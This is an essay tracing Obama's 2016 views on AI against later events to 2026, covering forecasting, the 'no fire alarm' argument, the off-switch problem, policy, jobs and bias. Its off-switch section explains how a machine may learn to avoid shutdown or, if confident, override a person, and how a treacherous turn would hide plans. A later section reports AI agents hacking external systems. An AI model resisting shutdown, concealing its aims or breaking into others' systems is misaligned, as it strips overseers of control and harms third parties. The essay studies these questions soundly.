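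People in the camp accepted that the arrival date of human-level AI mattered to some extent. Anthony Aguirre said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that if it were eight years away, "we should be freaking out right now". If it were infinitely far away, he would rather spend more on nuclear weapons, global warming and biotechnology. He said most people seemed to expect it in 30 to 50 years, which felt comfortable but was "not that long". He concluded that forecasting deserved more effort, and he and Obama agreed on this.

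### Whether anyone would see it coming

Obama's plan was to watch for milestones and trust people to act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked that idea in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), though he was not writing about Obama. He began with a psychology experiment from the 1960s in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10 per cent of students reported it.

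Yudkowsky thought the students who were with other people were afraid of looking foolish, a problem that a fire alarm solves. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he wrote that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that it lets everyone know it is "socially okay to react". Once it rings, each person knows that all the others have heard it too, and nobody loses face by leaving.

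Yudkowsky argued that general AI will have no fire alarm, meaning no single advance that makes it respectable for everyone to worry at once. After each advance, some experts will still say, perhaps sincerely, that general AI is decades away. He claimed that important inventions very often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists close to the work. For example, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

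Yudkowsky also described asking the speakers on a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them chose a high score on a test of common sense in reading sentences. Within months researchers made a large and unexpected advance on that test, though not enough to prove the speaker wrong. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that experts who are sure general AI is far off do not have a detailed picture of what will come before it. If he was right, few researchers could supply the milestones that officials had asked them for.

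One reader of the essay objected that AI has had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. The White House report supports this objection, since it cited a review showing that forecasters kept putting general AI within 20 years. Yudkowsky's examples are also all inventions that worked. They show that a breakthrough can surprise the people making it, but not how often that happens. Working that out would require also counting the cases in which experts said "decades away" and were right.

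Katja Grace, whose earlier work on technology forecasting had been evidence against a fast takeoff, made a better objection. Grace (2021) took the claim to be that no development will ever make worry about general AI "socially acceptable instead of embarrassing" to everyone at once. She agreed that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching. But she denied that fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky described, because people often ignore them, and that societies usually need one. In her account, evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few people speak early and bear the embarrassment until others join them. If people normally come to act on dangers this way, the lack of an alarm for AI is not especially bad news.

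The Covid-19 pandemic is a fitting test, because Obama had offered pandemic planning as a model for dealing with AI, and it gives some support to both Grace and Yudkowsky. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, which is about as close to a fire alarm as public health has, and many governments did little until March. Grace was right that an alarm may change less than one would hope. But the gradual process she relied on was also too slow to prevent a disaster, and Yudkowsky's practical advice still holds. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted him as saying that the choice is to act without an alarm or to wait until it is "too late to help much".

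A government could avoid part of the problem by deciding in advance what it will do when a given milestone is reached, so that nobody has to be the first to look frightened. The council wanted officials to track milestones but had not tied any action to them.

### The power cord

Obama joked about the power cord but did not address the off-switch problem, which is that a machine may learn to avoid being switched off. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind had worked on this problem in 2016. In their example, a robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, someone switches the robot off and brings it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, their method gets such a robot to ignore the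 interruptions in its training data.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a machine that would have a positive reason to accept being stopped. Their machine's only aim is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action, and can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

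Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the machine defers to a person who always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the person blocks the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the person has information the machine lacks. Whatever the numbers, if the person judges correctly, deferring never does worse on average than acting or switching off, because it replaces every bad outcome with 0 and leaves the good ones unchanged. It does strictly better than both whenever the machine assigns some probability to a good outcome and some to a bad one.

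The advantage of deferring disappears when the machine is certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both give 10. If the person sometimes stops a good action by mistake, deferring gives less than 10 on average, so by the machine's own estimate, ignoring the switch is better for the person.

The table extends the example to a person who makes the wrong call one time in ten, in either direction.

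| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the stakes are equal on both sides, deferring is better than acting only when the person's error rate is lower than the machine's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. A machine that is 60 per cent confident should defer to a person who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but one that is 99 per cent confident should defer only to a person who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. A machine that learns about people as it works will usually grow more confident, so it may have less reason to leave the switch alone over time.

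Sometimes we would want that, since a self-driving car should not stop on a motorway because a toddler has pressed a button. The danger is a machine that is confident but mistaken, because it would override the person when the person was right. Designers would therefore have to make sure the machine had the right amount of doubt, and the game provides no method for doing that.

It also assumes that the machine's only goal is to serve the person's interests. A machine with some other goal gains nothing from the person's judgement and has Bostrom's original reason to avoid being stopped. The person at the switch can help only if they know what the machine is about to do, and in the game they learn this only if the machine chooses to propose its action first. A machine preparing a treacherous turn would hide its plan until it could no longer be switched off.

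## How the claims and the speakers' views had fared by December 2026

After he left office, Obama continued to treat AI mainly as a question of work. In a May 2017 speech in Milan, covered by Fortune, he said driverless vehicles would be safer and more convenient, but three or four million Americans earned their living by driving. He wanted a "reorganization of the social compact" that would spread work around, so that a few people did not work 80 or 90 hours a week for huge incomes while others struggled to support a family. He admitted that as president he had not entirely succeeded in thinking about which parts of the economy would disappear because of technology over 20 or 30 years.

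In 2016 Obama suspected that AI would be "slightly different" from earlier technologies. He was surer by autumn 2023, when he talked to The Verge a few hours after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* quotes him as saying that the more he looked into AI, the more he thought "it is going to be that disruptive", and that people would have to think differently about jobs and the economy.

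By 2025 Obama had also changed his mind about who would lose out. In the *Wired* interview he expected highly skilled people to prosper and low-wage workers to become redundant. At Hamilton College in April 2025 he said that the best models already wrote code better than 60 or 70 per cent of programmers, and that much of this well-paid work would disappear, though he still expected the best programmers to gain.

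The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* records his answers to two young leaders in the foundation's programmes. He told one of them that government had usually helped to pay for technological revolutions, including the internet, whereas private companies controlled AI. He had used a similar point in 2016 to argue for public research money, but now he used it to argue for "some public regulatory structure", and he said he had not yet seen an effective one. He suggested that people working on AI rally the public around a short list of issues: lost jobs, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarks that distinguish real content from fabricated. This fits what he told *Wired*, that he wanted a light touch at first and more government involvement as products matured.

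### September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Obama spoke at a private fundraiser in Manhattan with Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives. He said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and "can be dangerous" if people didn't get on top of it. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) adds that he urged Jeffries to prepare a framework for a public conversation if Democrats won the House, and wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to make AI central to their campaigns. Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quotes more of the transcript his office released. He wanted Democrats to present plans for safety and for protecting children, and to ask where jobs would be lost and how to respond.

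None of the published quotations from the fundraiser mentions extinction or loss of control. Reuters raised those risks itself, citing warnings by two researchers at the AI company Anthropic. According to Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026), Obama said he was not a "doomer".

He did raise the subject himself four days later, in a statement on X. Gil (2026) reports in *Barack Obama* that Obama wrote he was neither an "accelerationist" expecting a techno-utopia nor a doomer who thought AI would "inevitably lead to humanity's destruction". He listed catastrophe among the outcomes that would depend on choices people were making now. Few people would meet his narrow definition of a doomer. Bostrom had told the *Financial Times* in 2016 that early work was justified even if the risk was 1 per cent, and someone who put the risk at 30 per cent could still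 agree with all of Obama's statement.

The larger change was in what Obama said about the speed of AI progress. His administration had wanted more AI research partly to speed up progress. In the statement, he called it a "good and necessary first step" that the heads of the leading laboratories had agreed on the need to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed this on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Amodei also asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

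President Trump took the opposite view. On the day of Obama's fundraiser, a reporter asked Trump if he had any concerns about AI, and he said his only one was what would happen if the United States didn't win. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he said that "we can put guardrails" but that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". The next day, according to Gil, he called the fears a hoax.

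Trump also said that winning would help to deal with the risks. That argument is somewhat persuasive if the danger is what a rival country might do with AI, which was close to Obama's worry in 2016. It is much less persuasive if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, because being ahead of China does not make a system easier to control. A lead could allow time for safety work, but only if whoever is ahead is willing to give up some of that lead by slowing down.

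### Ito after the interview

Ito developed the position he had taken with Obama. His 2017 essay *Resisting Reduction* criticised the belief in a coming singularity as something like a religion, which treats the world's problems as computations that need only enough processing power. He thought complex systems such as societies and ecosystems could not be reduced in that way, and that designers should see themselves as participants in these systems and stop trying to control them from outside. He again preferred "extended intelligence" to a contest between people and machines.

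The essay is a better reply to the enthusiasts than to Bostrom. If human values are too complicated to compute, a powerful machine pursuing a simplified version of them is more dangerous, and Ito gives no reason to think that nobody will build one.

Ito also helped direct money towards the questions he had raised. In January 2017 the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center became the main academic homes of a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI. The money came from private donors, including Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, which partly confirmed Obama's fear that public values would go without public money. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in Ito's group, argued in *The Intercept* in 2019 that the academic interest in "ethical AI" had served technology companies that wanted to avoid binding law. Ito resigned from MIT in September 2019 over his financial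 ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

### The existential-risk camp turns to prohibition

MIRI had welcomed the White House report and advised against broad regulation, but it later reversed its position. In a January 2024 strategy update, it said that research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Nate Soares, who had written MIRI's cautious submission to the White House, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2025.

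The Future of Life Institute moved in the same direction. Its 2015 open letter had not mentioned superintelligence. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Yoshua Bengio signed both. Signing the statement meant supporting a halt to development, whereas even someone who doubted the whole superintelligence scenario could have signed the letter. The statement was a few lines long and did not specify who would judge the consensus or enforce the ban. It attracted people who agree on little else, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon were due to appear together at an institute event.

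Musk's actions are harder to describe as a single position. In March 2023 he signed another of the institute's letters, which asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. In September 2026 Stanciuc listed it with Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies building most of America's frontier models. These choices are consistent if he thought that others would build the technology anyway and that only a rule binding everyone would help. But each new competitor makes it harder for the rest to slow down, and Soares warned the White House in 2016 about developers who cut corners for fear of losing a race.

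### Two milestones out of three

In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council collected three kinds of milestones: a single system handling a growing range of loosely defined tasks, separate methods merging into one, and progress on transfer learning.

Transfer learning advanced almost at once. In November 2016, a month after the report, Google researchers described a system that could translate between language pairs for which it had seen no example translations, because it had learned each language in combination with others. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 went much further. Though trained only to predict the next piece of text, it could translate, answer questions and write verse after seeing a few examples or none. This also met much of the second milestone, since researchers had previously built a separate system for each of these tasks.

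Progress toward the remaining milestone has been mixed, because software has advanced much faster than robots. A single model now takes on a wide range of loosely defined work on a computer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The council's own example, however, was a housecleaning robot, which would have been a poor guide to AI's progress on computer work. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the machine remotely through chores it could not do alone. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried the robot found that a person was controlling it throughout.

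The two milestones that AI passed gave some warning, since GPT-3 appeared six years before the laboratories' leaders asked to slow down. But the council had not said what to do when they were passed. Its proposal that companies tell the government about important advances came closest to becoming law in October 2023, when Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

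### "At least decades"

The council thought general AI was at least decades away, and its covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years, or before late 2036. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described AI automating AI research during 2027 and superintelligence following within months. It presented this timeline as plausible, though some of its authors expected these developments to take longer.

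Some people inside the laboratories also thought very powerful AI might arrive soon. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Gil reports. This is one researcher's account of what colleagues believed, and it gives no probability, but it implies that they took seriously the possibility of very powerful AI before 2030.

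The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more cautious in *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They expected the economic and social effects to take decades however fast AI laboratories progressed, because organisations are slow to change how they work and are rightly careful where mistakes have serious consequences.

Obama's advisers have not been proved wrong, since half of their 20 years remain, but "very unlikely" now looks much too confident. Obama had expected his children or grandchildren to see general AI coming and "figure it out". Ten years later, he was asking the next Speaker of the House to have a plan.

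### Jobs and bias

In December 2016 the White House published estimates of the threat to low-wage workers that Obama had feared. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* used ratings of how easily machines could do different occupations to estimate that automation would put pressure on 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 per cent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 per cent of those paying more. The report also cited two estimates of the share of American jobs at high risk, 9 per cent and 47 per cent. The lower one was based on the separate tasks within a job, many of which are hard to automate even when others are easy.

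The clearest early losses did not follow that pattern, and experience seems to have protected people better than a high-paying occupation did. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to track employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in these occupations had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs, and the losses were concentrated where AI replaced work rather than helping people do it.

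That finding covers only one group of workers, and higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring hit some of the same occupations at about the same time. The study tried to remove such effects by comparing workers within the same firm. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole labour market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings can be right, because a sharp fall in hiring among the youngest workers in a few occupations barely shows in national totals. So Obama was right to expect AI to disrupt work, but this evidence doesn't support his original view of who would suffer first, and mass unemployment had not appeared by late 2025.

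Research on bias has complicated Ito's hope for extended intelligence. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington and elsewhere asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. People working alone, or with an AI system that had no racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Pairing a person with a machine, as in the council's lymph node example, helps when each corrects the other's mistakes, but many people in this experiment followed the system's biased preferences.

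### Security and alignment in the same incident

In 2016 Obama was much more worried about hostile hackers than about machines taking over. In 2026 Reuters reported cases of AI agents "going rogue to hack external systems" and named them as one cause of that September's fears of extinction. These cases do not fit neatly into either of Obama's categories.

Any such break-in is a security failure, because better defences would have protected the system's owner. If the agent breaks into a stranger's computers when nobody wanted it to, that is also an alignment failure. Better defences would not change the agent, and it may do the same to the next system it meets. The missile-launching program Obama described was dangerous because it obeyed a hostile owner, but a rogue agent can be dangerous even when there is no enemy.

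Russell's point about objectives that leave something out could be enough to explain a break-in of this kind, since an agent scored only on finishing its task has no reason to leave a stranger's computers alone. This is a simpler explanation than a treacherous turn, which would require the agent to have been hiding its aims, and the break-in by itself does not show that.
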